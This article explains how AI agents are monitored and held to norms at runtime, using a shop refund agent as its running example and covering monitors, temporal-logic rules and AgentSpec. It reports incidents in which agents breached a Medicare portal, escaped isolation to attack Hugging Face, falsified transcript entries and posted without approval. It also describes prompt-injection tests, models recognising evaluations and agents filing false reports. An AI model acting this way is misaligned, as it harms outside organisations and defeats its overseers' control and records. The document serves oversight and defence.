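# Monitoring AI agents at runtime and enforcing norms on them: effects on autonomy and sources of bias

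## What norms, monitors and enforcement are

Runtime monitoring of AI agents means recording what an agent does while it works and checking its steps against rules of conduct. Enforcement is whatever an organisation does to make agents follow those rules, such as blocking, changing, undoing or penalising an action, or sending it to a person for a decision. Both matter more as organisations let agents read mailboxes, move money and edit shared documents without a person at each step.

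An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out a sequence of actions, usually through software tools, to complete a task. In most current agents, that model is a large language model. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that the model settles the actions, their order and their number only during the task. Two runs of the same agent on the same task can therefore differ, and Kaptein and colleagues have seen runs ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. An auditor can read in advance the fixed series of functions that a conventional workflow program calls, but can't do the same for an agent because its actions aren't fixed beforehand.

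### A refund agent and its three norms

Take an agent that handles complaints at an online shop. It has tools for reading customer records, issuing refunds and sending email. The shop's managers have set three norms for it:

1. No refund above 200 euros without a manager's prior approval.
2. No email to an outside address after the agent has read customer records.
3. An answer to every complaint within 24 hours.

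An outside address is any address other than the shop's own and the one the customer registered with the order. Without this definition, the second norm would forbid the replies that the third requires.

A norm is a statement of what an agent must, may or must not do under stated conditions. Researchers usually sort norms into obligations, permissions and prohibitions, as *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* does (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024). The shop's first two norms are prohibitions, and the third is an obligation with a deadline. The first also implies a permission, since a refund of 150 euros needs no approval. The word "norm" has a wider meaning outside computer science. *Monitoring norms* (Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, 2018) distinguishes legal, social, moral and rational norms by their source and by who monitors them. The shop's norms most resemble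 legal ones, because an authority issues them in writing and is responsible for enforcing them.

A checker needs different information for each of the three norms. For the first, it has to know whether an approval came earlier. The second concerns a combination of steps. Reading a record and sending an email are each harmless, but doing them in that order may leak data, and Kaptein and colleagues note that inspecting either step alone would miss the leak. The third norm is violated when nothing happens, so the checker needs a clock.

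### One refund request through the loop

All this checking uses the trace, the recorded sequence of an agent's steps with their inputs and outputs. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) include the user's messages, the model's messages, tool calls and their results in the trace, but not the model's internal reasoning. A runtime monitor is a component that reads the trace while the agent works and judges whether a norm is broken or about to be.

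Suppose a customer complains that a coffee machine for 340 euros arrived broken. The trace might run as follows.

| Time | Event | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The complaint arrives | The 24-hour clock starts |
| 09:01 | The agent reads the customer's record | The ban on outside email now applies |
| 09:02 | The model writes that a manager has approved the refund | No change |
| 09:03 | The agent requests a refund of 340 euros | Reject; the request goes to a manager |
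| 09:40 | A manager approves in the shop's approval system | The approval goes on record for this order and amount |
| 09:41 | The agent requests the refund again | Permit |
| 09:43 | The agent tries to email the customer's record to a courier firm | Reject |
| 09:44 | The agent writes to the customer's registered address | Permit; the clock stops |

The request at 09:03 passes through four stages: recording, checking, deciding and intervening. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) defines each stage precisely in a software architecture called AgenticRV.

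An adapter, a piece of code at the boundary between the agent and a tool, records the request as an event with five parts: an identifier, the adapter it came from, its kind, a timestamp and its data, here the order number and the amount. A trace is a finite sequence of these events in the order they were delivered. Some adapters only report operations. Others hold the operation until the check is complete, and only these can stop a refund.

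For the checking stage, Ferrando defines a monitor as a machine with a state. On receiving an observation σ in state *q*, it moves to a new state *q′* = δ(*q*, σ) and returns either a verdict λ(*q′*) or no verdict. For the 200-euro norm, the state would hold the recorded approvals and the pending refund. At 09:03 the pending refund is 340 euros and no approvals are recorded, so the verdict is a rejection. Engineers can write such a monitor in several formal languages, and the definition applies to all of them.

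Deciding is a separate stage because several monitors may return verdicts on one request. AgenticRV first translates the verdicts into a common vocabulary, for example permit, reject, inconclusive and error, and then combines them according to a policy. Under one built-in policy, a single rejection overrides any number of permissions. The last stage, the intervention, carries out the decision. Here the adapter withholds the call from the refund tool and passes the request to a manager, but interventions other than blocking are also available. The adapter then records the intervention as another event.

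Ferrando does not count a model's statement that someone has approved an action, such as the line at 09:02, as evidence of approval, because the model produced that text itself. The approval at 09:40 counts because it came from a system that the agent does not write to. It also has to be tied to this order, or approval for one refund would count as approval for the next.

A trace should include attempts even when they have no effect, so the 09:03 request belongs in it although the shop paid out nothing. Under the rule "the agent never requests an unapproved refund", that request is a permanent violation. If the shop blocks everything while a rule is broken, it will also block the 09:41 request, even though the manager approved it. Ferrando's remedy is a gate that checks only whether the current request is permissible given the relevant history, while a separate audit monitor keeps the record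 of the earlier attempt. Clearing the monitor's memory after each rejection would be a poor substitute because it might also delete approvals or the withdrawal of an approval.

The loop can also run after the agent has acted. A shop that rents its agent from an outside supplier may receive logs but have no way to hold a request. Kaptein and colleagues call this the retrospective mode, which can detect a violation and raise an alert, but only after the money has gone.

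Older research describes a similar loop with more roles. Yan and colleagues discuss a model in which a detector, an evaluator and an executor together cover the four stages. The model also has a controller, which checks whether past sanctions had any effect, and a legislator, which revises the norms based on experience. The shop would eventually need both. If managers approve every refund between 200 and 300 euros, the limit is probably too low.

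### Regimentation, sanctions and two kinds of autonomy

Enforcement can work before or after a violation. Regimentation makes a violation impossible. The gate at the refund tool regiments the first norm if every refund goes through it, but an agent that can write and run its own code might reach the payment system directly. A sanction is a penalty applied after a violation, so the agent can still violate the norm. Instead of installing a gate, the shop could let the 340 euros go out and then assign fewer complaints to that agent and more to a competing product.

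Papers differ in what they mean by "enforcement" and "sanction". *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) uses "enforcement" only for reactions that follow detection and treats regimentation as separate, whereas Yan and colleagues count both as enforcement. The wider sense fits language-model agents better, because one program often blocks some actions and only reports others. Yan and colleagues also include rewards for compliance in "sanction", though the term usually means only a penalty.

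Regimentation is probably the right choice for the refund limit, but it cannot enforce every norm. A gate cannot make an agent answer a complaint it has ignored, so the 24-hour norm depends on reminders, handing the case to a person, or consequences afterwards. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* adds that designers sometimes prefer to let agents make flexible decisions about compliance. According to *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018), regimentation causes a loss of autonomy. Sanctions let an agent choose whether to comply, though a violation may reduce its resources.

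Autonomy has two senses here. The agent's autonomy is the range of actions and plans it can choose among without permission. This describes what the software can do and implies nothing about its moral status. The user's autonomy is a person's power to decide what an agent does on their behalf. One block can reduce both. If the customer asks the agent to send her refund confirmation to her accountant, the second norm stops the email, which restricts the agent and also takes away her choice about her own data. A norm can also reduce one and increase the other. The approval rule narrows what the agent can do alone and gives the manager a decision that the agent would otherwise have made.

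### Errors and bias

Monitors make mistakes, and two rates describe their accuracy. The true positive rate is the share of real violations that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of permitted actions that it flags.

Kekatos and colleagues, for example, checked recorded runs of GPT-4o against five general rules. The runs came from AgentDojo, a public test collection in which an attacker plants instructions in the material an agent reads. Each rule required an approval or confirmation before a risky kind of action, such as deleting a file or moving money. The rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1 per cent) and 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3 per cent). These figures count whole runs, so they only approximate rates for single actions. Because there were so few harmless runs, the rate for those could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 38 per cent.

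The second rate is the bigger problem because violations are usually rare. If one run in a hundred contained a violation, a monitor with these rates would flag about 70 of the 100 violations in 10,000 runs, along with about 2,900 runs that contained none. Roughly one alarm in 42 would be real. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for sorting cases for human review but not for automatic blocking. They trace the problem to the recordings, which contain no approvals, so every risky action looked unapproved. The same would happen in the shop if managers approved refunds by telephone, because the approvals would not be recorded.

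Monitoring bias is systematic error that favours or burdens some people, agents or authors more than others. A monitor can be biased even if its overall error rate is low. For example, the shop's monitor might wrongly hold 5 per cent of permitted refunds overall, but 2 per cent for the four-fifths of customers who write in the shop's own language and 17 per cent for the remaining fifth.

Enforcement can also wrongly penalize well-behaved agents. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated groups of agents that competed for reward and could report each other for breaking norms. Any report removed its target from the competition. Half of the agents ran on a model corrupted by further training on bad advice and insecure code. In two of the three simulated settings, these agents filed false reports against their competitors, and the mechanism removed well-behaved agents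 almost as fast as the others. The errors came from agents with something to gain, so they were systematic rather than random.

Ye and Steinhardt identified which agents had broken a norm by using a judge model, a language model that decides whether an action breaks a norm. A more expensive judge model gave the same verdict on 81 to 89 per cent of agents, and the cheaper one tended to miss violations. A judge model can itself be biased, for instance if it treats text by one author more leniently than the same text by another.

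### Two research traditions

Most of this vocabulary is older than language-model agents. Regimentation and sanction come from the study of normative multi-agent systems, which are societies of software agents governed by norms. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) defines such a system by two features: the agents can decide whether to follow explicitly written norms, and the system specifies how far the agents may change those norms. Norms are therefore soft constraints that agents will sometimes break, so the system has to watch for violations and respond. The field drew on sociology and on deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Dastani and colleagues found in 2018 that most of its designs included a monitor as an abstract component, which hardly anyone had built.

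Traces, monitors and verdicts come from runtime verification, which checks a running program against a specification. The name dates from a workshop in 2001, and some of the early work was done at NASA's Ames Research Center, on software for spacecraft and rovers. The alternative is static verification, which checks, before a program runs, whether it will behave correctly. This requires a formal description of the program and often an impractical amount of computation. Runtime verification requires only the program's observable behaviour, but it covers only the runs that take place.

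*A Framework for Monitoring Agent-Based Normative Systems* had already combined the two fields. Its monitors used observations of agents' conduct to determine whether the agents had fulfilled their norms, and it tested this approach on electronic contracts. Dastani and colleagues explained that the combination works because a norm and a specification are both properties that a run of a system can satisfy or violate.

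Language models have created a practical need to monitor and enforce norms at runtime. Nobody has a formal description of what a large language model will do, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, judges static verification of whole systems that contain one to be impractical at present. Norms are also now written in ordinary language. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts the logical rules and guardian agents of older systems with the written instructions that steer agents today, and *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) anticipates agents that interpret social norms without a programmer encoding each situation. Such instructions are easy to write, but they don't enforce anything. Kaptein and colleagues observe that an agent with the refund limit in its instructions is less likely to exceed it, but nothing stops the payment if it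 does. This has led to interest in checks outside the model, at the point where a tool call passes through ordinary software. *AgentSpec* (2025), an early language for such checks, builds each rule from a triggering event, a condition and a response. One of its example rules requires the user's confirmation for a financial transaction above a set amount, which is close to the shop's first norm.

Sources disagree about how much recent work on language-model agents has learned from earlier research on norms. *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (2026) cites recent studies that apply ideas about norms to these agents. In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ghoroghi (2026) complains that the recent literature has been rebuilding parts of the earlier theory largely without drawing on it, and without its results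 on agents' incentives. The complaint has some merit, since Dastani and colleagues had already warned that an agent assigned to monitor others may have goals that conflict with honest monitoring. Eight years later, false reports in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations exploited that weakness.

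## Why agents are monitored after release

Monitoring costs money and produces false alarms, so an organisation needs a reason to continue it once an agent has passed its tests. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. The same agent can produce different traces for the same task.
2. Tests before release cover few of the situations the agent will meet.
3. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test.
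4. An agent can cause harm within minutes.
5. Someone must be able to find out what the agent did and answer for it.

If these hold, the organisation should record and check the agent's actions for as long as it is in use, and staff should be able to stop it.

### The limits of testing

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, describes tests before release as valuable but limited. A model can respond differently to identical inputs, and controlled tests leave out much of the variety of real use.

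Suppose the shop tests its refund agent on 300 complaints and finds no violation. An agent that breaks a norm in one run out of 100 would still pass this test about one time in twenty, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. If it handled 10,000 complaints a month after release, it would break the norm in about 100 of them. This calculation assumes that the test complaints resemble real ones. A new product line or an attacker's instructions hidden in a complaint would make the test less informative.

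The evidence that models behave differently under test is weaker. Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they act differently in use but doesn't show that they do. If models do change their behaviour, more tests won't solve the problem, because the models could recognise those too.

Gaps in testing are a reason to monitor agents in use, but a weekly review of the logs might be enough to learn how often they go wrong. Agents also need to be checked while they work because they can cause harm quickly. The refund agent in the earlier example requested 340 euros three minutes after the complaint arrived. Agents also have more ways to cause harm than they used to. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that the share of agents' tools that edit files, run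 code or carry out financial transactions rose from 27 to 65 per cent between November 2024 and February 2026. Accountability requires a complete record, but the record can be read later.

### Three incidents in 2026

Two of the year's best-documented incidents involved OpenAI models in training or testing, so they are evidence about how well organisations watch their agents, and only indirectly about what happens after release. The third involved an agent that staff at Meta were already using.

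On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. It took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and used an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there found the message a day and a half later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

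OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). OpenAI had the evidence in its records but didn't look for it until August. It found the breach while reviewing training incidents after the attack on Hugging Face (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

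TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie* reported that Kwon also told the hearing OpenAI now monitors its tests in real time, and that this had allowed it to notify New South Wales of a later breach within 48 hours. If he is right, monitoring considerably shortened the delay in notification but didn't keep the agent out.

From 11 to 13 July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using the agents to test its models' hacking abilities and had meant to keep them apart from each other and from the internet. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700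 joined the attack. The investigators had over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. Most transcripts lacked small parts, but the investigators could still reconstruct much of what the agents did and why.

OpenAI's report lists several warnings that its staff had received. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access, and three alerts followed.

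| Date | What alerted staff | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Scanning of the internal network | Traced it to a security evaluation and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Heavy agent traffic had made an internal software server unavailable | Found that agents had gained control of the server, took it offline and revoked their credentials; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity | Stopped the evaluation and, on 20 July, found evidence linking it to Hugging Face |

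Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* reported that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and said its own AI was integral to detecting it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. On-call staff identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of it in early July.

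OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system, which reads models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. METR did not check this claim because its agreement with OpenAI excluded safeguards. Even if the claim is right, an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had stopped the run, and nobody stopped it in June.

In March, a Meta engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval, according to internal messages and an incident report seen by The Information. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reported that, for almost two hours, Meta employees could then see company and user data they were not authorised to see. Neither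 that article nor Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* identifies who noticed the problem. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data. An unnamed source said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access, according to Engadget's summary of The Information's report. Meta's internal report also mentioned other, unspecified causes.

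The agent only gave advice in a forum post, and an employee who acted on it made the change that exposed the data. Srikumar and Nguyen overstate the agent's part when they write that it exposed the data. A monitor that required approval for forum posts could have stopped the advice from appearing. Monitoring the agent's trace for data leaks would have found nothing, because the agent didn't make the change, and a daily review would have come too late.

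The Meta case supports checking actions before they take effect, and the Medicare case supports keeping records and reading them promptly. The Medicare case also shows that records make an organisation answerable only if outsiders learn what they contain. In that case, OpenAI held the trace and decided when to tell the Australian government. Commenting on another incident, the company said that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the most serious ones.

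### The cost of logging and review

Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. They argue that recording every model call, reasoning step and tool call would cost too much, and that the data would be spread across companies that don't share it. Automated checks also need computing power, and people have to review what the checks flag. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71 per cent of computer security analysts, who face thousands of alerts a day, suffer from burnout.

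METR estimates that its team of three used about $400,000 in computing credits over six days on the Hugging Face investigation, which OpenAI provided free. Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so the team used AI agents to analyse them. These agents overlooked a large amount of data for one chart, invented differences between two datasets, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about.

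Checking in two stages can cut the cost of monitoring. The AI developer Anthropic used classifiers to detect policy violations in its models' outputs, which added 23 per cent to the cost of running the models. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic reduced this to about 1 per cent by running a light check on all outputs and a full analysis only on those the light check flagged. If the full analysis would still add 23 per cent when applied to everything, the light check can flag no more than about 4 per cent of the traffic. However, violations that the light check misses never reach the full analysis. These figures are also for checks on model outputs, and checking long sequences of tool calls may cost more.

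Srikumar and Nguyen also recommend monitoring high-risk agents more closely than others, and they cite network security, where operators may record only one packet in 1,000. Sampling measures common errors well but often misses rare, serious ones. A one-in-1,000 sample of OpenAI's runs would almost certainly have missed the run that reached the Medicare portal. The same sampling rate would leave the shop unable to explain most of its refunds. As a compromise, the shop could reasonably record every refund and outgoing email but only a sample of the agent's reasoning.

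Cost therefore rules out recording and reviewing everything every agent does, but it is a much weaker objection to closely monitoring a few dangerous actions. Postponing the work can also be expensive. Information Age reported that in the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day and using around 7,000 dedicated processors to review about 50 petabytes of data. By the hearing, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of security incidents. Some of that review would have been necessary anyway, but checks while the agents were running would have warned those organisations earlier.

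### Surveillance of people in the logs

A trace of the refund agent's work may contain a customer's address, what she bought and why she was unhappy with it, which could include details about her health. She contacted the shop to get her money back, and monitoring the agent means someone else may read her messages. The trace also shows how quickly each manager approves refunds, so the shop could use it to watch its staff.

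A monitor's records could also expose secrets, because agents pass along whatever data they are handling. Fortune (2026) reported that agents visiting a Vanderbilt University website had left their search queries and one user's access key in an ordinary web log that anyone could see.

Srikumar and Nguyen reply that privacy protections should be part of the log format from the start, with limits on what the log records, who can read it and how long the organisation keeps it. To check the shop's refund limit, a monitor needs the order number, the amount and any approval. Checking the email norm requires the recipient's address and a note of whether the agent has read customer records, but not the records themselves. The 24-hour norm requires only two timestamps. None of these checks requires the text of the complaint, so the shop could leave it out of the log.

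This works only for norms that depend on a few facts. A judge model looking for deception has to read much of the conversation and perhaps the agent's reasoning. Deleting records early can also destroy evidence. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, it would have had no trace of the Medicare breach by August. But those records came from training and evaluation, so keeping them intruded less on customers than keeping the shop's correspondence would. The privacy objection is strongest against storing full conversations indefinitely in case they turn out to be useful. Where full text is necessary, the shop could restrict access to it, delete most of it after a short time, and keep only the traces under investigation for longer. Privacy law also limits what the shop may keep.

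### False reassurance

A monitor can make an organisation less careful if managers treat its silence as proof that nothing is wrong. The rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested raised no alarm in about 30 per cent of successful attacks and 71 per cent of harmless runs. If one run in 100 contains a violation and the monitor flags nothing, the chance of a violation in that run falls from 1 per cent to about 0.4 per cent:

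(0.01 × 0.30) / (0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.71) ≈ 0.004

That is an improvement, but a manager who reads silence as safety would be wrong about once in 235 quiet runs.

The trace may also be false. METR found that agents had falsified some entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. All of these cases were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out successful tampering that left no sign. OpenAI says that none of the attempts to manipulate these records that it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different logs.

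Alarms can also give false reassurance if staff get used to dismissing them. OpenAI's new procedure is meant to prevent this. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor surfacing worrying activity, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under such a rule, staff would probably have paused the evaluation that set off the alert on 27 June unless they had shown the activity to be harmless. The rule will also stop some harmless work, so its value depends on the false positive rate.

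OpenAI is also adding automated probes to test regularly whether its controls work. The shop could do the same on a small scale by feeding its monitor a made-up request for a 500-euro refund without approval and checking whether it reaches a manager. Such tests would measure how many known kinds of violation the monitor catches, but not whether it catches kinds that nobody has thought to test. False reassurance is a good reason to reject a monitor that nobody tests or whose alarms nobody has the authority to act on, but not one with a known error rate and a person responsible for responding.

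### Narrow permissions and better training

Some critics think preventing harm should take priority over monitoring. They would limit what an agent can reach, for example by running it in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. Srikumar and Nguyen answer that relying on constraints alone means assuming that people can predict failures, whereas monitoring is for the failures they can't predict. This is only partly right, because some constraints limit harm without anyone predicting its cause. If the payment system refuses any refund above 200 euros that a manager has not approved, it limits the loss from a single refund whether the agent misread a complaint or an attacker misled it.

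Permissions become harder to set when an agent needs several powers that are dangerous together. The refund agent has to read customer records and write to customers, so the shop can't remove either power without making the agent less useful. Constraints can also fail. Agents got past the isolation and network controls in OpenAI's evaluation environment through previously unknown flaws. Advice from ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, combines constraints with human oversight. It tells individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and avoid giving them broad access, and also recommends that a person review, approve and monitor what they do.

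Some evidence supports better training and instructions. After the attack, OpenAI tested how often its models tried to compromise systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level when the models ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its coding product. A monitor that catches 70 per cent of violations can't match that reduction, although OpenAI ran the tests itself and covered only one kind of evaluation.

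Even rare misconduct that remains after training can matter at scale. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and that one agent set up the main message board, which about 1,200 agents came to use. Training can also make conduct worse. When OpenAI reviewed the models' reasoning and actions, it found that forbidden probing of their surroundings had become more common during one of the training runs behind the attack. The training had rewarded agents that completed tasks this way. OpenAI needed records of the agents' reasoning and actions to discover this, and would need new ones to check whether a change in training had fixed it.

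Permissions and training can greatly reduce how much monitoring an agent needs. If an agent can only read meeting notes and summarise them for the person who asked, an occasional check of its work may be enough. The refund agent can spend the shop's money and send customers' data to strangers, so the shop has good reason to check those actions every time.

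## Writing norms as rules a machine can check

Before a monitor can check the refund agent's actions, someone has to turn the shop's norms into conditions that a program can evaluate. The norms forbid refunds above 200 euros without a manager's prior approval, forbid email to outside addresses once the agent has read customer records, and require an answer to every complaint within 24 hours. An employee would understand this wording, but a program needs more detail, such as when the ban on outside email ends and what counts as an answer.

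### Conditional norms

*Reasoning about Norms Revision* writes a norm as a list of four parts: a condition, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline and a sanction. The norm takes effect when the condition becomes true. It stays in force until the agent fulfils or violates it, or until the deadline arrives. A deadline can be an event as well as a time. In one of the paper's examples, the condition is that a car is on a certain road, the prohibition is driving above 15 km/h, and the sanction is a fine of 10,000 euros. The shop's norms could look like this:

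| Norm | Condition | Obligation or prohibition | Deadline | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | A complaint is open | Prohibition: paying a refund above 200 euros | A manager approves that refund | None, because a gate blocks the payment |
| Email | The agent has read a customer record | Prohibition: sending email to an outside address | The complaint closes | Staff take away the agent's email tool |
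| Answer | A complaint arrives | Obligation: answering the customer | 24 hours have passed | The shop gives this agent fewer complaints |

Approval is the refund norm's deadline because it lifts the ban. The original sentence for the email norm gave no deadline, so the managers had to choose one. Ending the ban when the complaint closes is safe only if the agent retains nothing from the record when it starts its next task.

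The four parts don't record who owes what to whom. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (Dam, Mahala and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format that also names who has the obligation and who benefits from it. This matters for the answer norm because if the agent breaks down overnight, the customer is still waiting, and the managers need to have decided whether the agent or the shop owes her a reply.

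### Temporal logic and the moment of violation

What exactly counts as a violation depends on the logical language in which designers write the norm. A common choice is temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. A formula in temporal logic is true or false of a trace. The shop needs six symbols:

- ¬*p* means that *p* is false.
- *p* → *q* means that if *p* is true, *q* is true as well.
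- □*p* means that *p* is true now and at every later step.
- ◇*p* means that *p* is true now or at some later step.
- ◇≤24h *p* means that *p* is true now or becomes true within 24 hours.
- ◆*p* means that *p* is true now or was true at some earlier step.

If each complaint has its own trace, the three norms become:

1. □(*paid* → ◆*approved*)
2. □(*read* → □¬*sent*)
3. □(*complaint* → ◇≤24h *answered*)

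Here *paid* means the shop pays a refund above 200 euros, and *approved* means a manager approves that refund. *Read* means the agent reads a customer record, and *sent* means an email goes to an outside address. The first formula is true if a manager approves every such refund before the shop pays it. The second is true if no email goes to an outside address after the agent reads a record, and the third is true if every complaint gets an answer within 24 hours. The agent's rejected request for 340 euros doesn't make the first formula false, because *paid* refers to the payment and not the request.

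A gate has to allow or block an email before it goes out, so it can check only what has already happened. Engineers can therefore rewrite the second formula as □(*sent* → ¬◆*read*), which says that whenever an outside email goes out, the agent has not read a record. Both versions rule out the same traces.

The first two formulas are violated at the moment of the payment or the email, and the third once 24 hours have passed without an answer. Nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Logicians call such rules safety properties. A monitor can detect a violation from a finite trace, but it usually can't confirm that the rule holds while the agent is still running, because the next step may break it.

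Without the time limit, the third norm would be □(*complaint* → ◇*answered*), which requires every complaint to be answered eventually. This is a liveness property, so no finite trace can refute it, because every finite trace can be continued in a way that satisfies it. For example, a customer who has waited three years may still get an answer tomorrow. A finite trace can't confirm the rule either, because another complaint may arrive and go unanswered, so a monitor would always return "inconclusive".

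An obligation that a machine is meant to enforce should have a deadline, or at least an event by which the agent must have acted, such as the closing of the case. The monitor's clock also has to add events to the trace, because an agent that ignores a complaint may produce no events.

### The policy function

Temporal formulas define which traces are acceptable. A gate needs a decision about one proposed action. In their March 2026 paper, Kaptein and colleagues describe this decision as a function:

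π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

*A* is the agent's identity, with registered details such as its purpose and owner. *P* is its trace so far, and *s*\* is the action it proposes to take next. Σ is the state of the organisation, meaning facts that no single agent's trace contains, such as which other agents have seen which data. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy, which for most policies is 0 or 1. The email norm gives 1 if *s*\* is an email to an outside address and *P* includes reading a customer record, and 0 otherwise. The program can store a yes-or-no value that changes when the agent first reads a record, so it doesn't have to search the whole trace each time.

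The email norm also shows the limits of other controls. An instruction in the agent's prompt can't block the email, just as it couldn't block a refund above the limit. A fixed permission can block actions, but it usually depends only on the agent and the type of action, so reading a record doesn't change whether the agent may send an email. The agent needs to read records and send emails to do its work, but if the shop permits both, the permissions don't prevent the leak.

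A permission that also depends on the recipient could limit the agent to the shop's own addresses and the customer's registered one. That would stop the leak, but it would also stop harmless messages that the norm allows, such as a question to a courier about collection times, sent before the agent has opened any record. The shop might accept this for simplicity, but it would then be enforcing a stricter norm than its managers wrote.

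A policy needs Σ when there is more than one agent. Suppose the refund agent reads a record and passes the address to a second agent, which emails it to a stranger. The second agent never read a record, so a policy applied only to its trace would return 0.

Kaptein and colleagues require the function to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same result and an auditor can reproduce any decision. A judge model may not meet this requirement. They suggest treating its verdict as a step in the trace, which a deterministic policy can then read.

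Some policies return a value between 0 and 1. In one example, the value for sending data outside is the highest sensitivity level of any data the agent has accessed, divided by the maximum level. If the most sensitive data it has accessed is customer records, at level 2 of 5, the result is 0.4. When several policies apply, the total is one minus the product of the chances that each is not violated. Three policies at 0.2 each give 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49, so an action that would pass each policy alone can be blocked when they are combined. The formula treats the policies as independent, so 0.49 is too high if all three respond to the same fact.

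The paper reports no experiment. It describes a product from Kyvvu, where Kaptein and Khan work, that uses the scores only as a rough measure of severity. Turning the scores into probabilities would require many traces in which people had marked the actual violations, and Kaptein and colleagues say that not enough of these exist yet. Until they do, the 0.4 above can be used to rank one email against another, but it doesn't mean that 40 per cent of such emails are violations.

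### AgentSpec

*AgentSpec* does come with a working implementation and tests. In this language, the shop's refund norm might look like this:

```
rule @large_refund
trigger IssueRefund
check
  amount_above_200
  !approved_by_manager
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

The trigger can be an action the agent is about to take, a change in its surroundings, or the end of its task. The lines under "check" are predicates, conditions that are either true or false, and the exclamation mark means "not". If all the predicates are true, the rule triggers one of four responses: stopping the agent, asking the user, running an action chosen in advance, or telling the model about the violation so that it can plan a different step. In the shop, the user is the customer, who would confirm her own refund, so the question has to go to a manager instead.

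Engineers do most of the translation when they write the predicates, which are ordinary Python functions. Each predicate receives the user's request and the trace so far, so it could check whether the agent has read a customer record. The rule language has no built-in way to express a deadline, so engineers would have to supply a clock event for the 24-hour norm.

*AgentSpec* tests hand-written rules for three kinds of agent on existing collections of risky tasks. It then uses OpenAI's o1 model to write rules for the same agents.

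| Agent | Risky test material | Rules written by people | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming agent | 750 instructions in 25 categories | Flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run | Caught 87 per cent of new cases |
| Household robot | 250 tasks in 10 categories | Prevented every hazardous task | Caught 96 per cent of new cases |
| Self-driving car | 8 traffic scenarios | Prevented violations in all 8 | Prevented violations in 5 |

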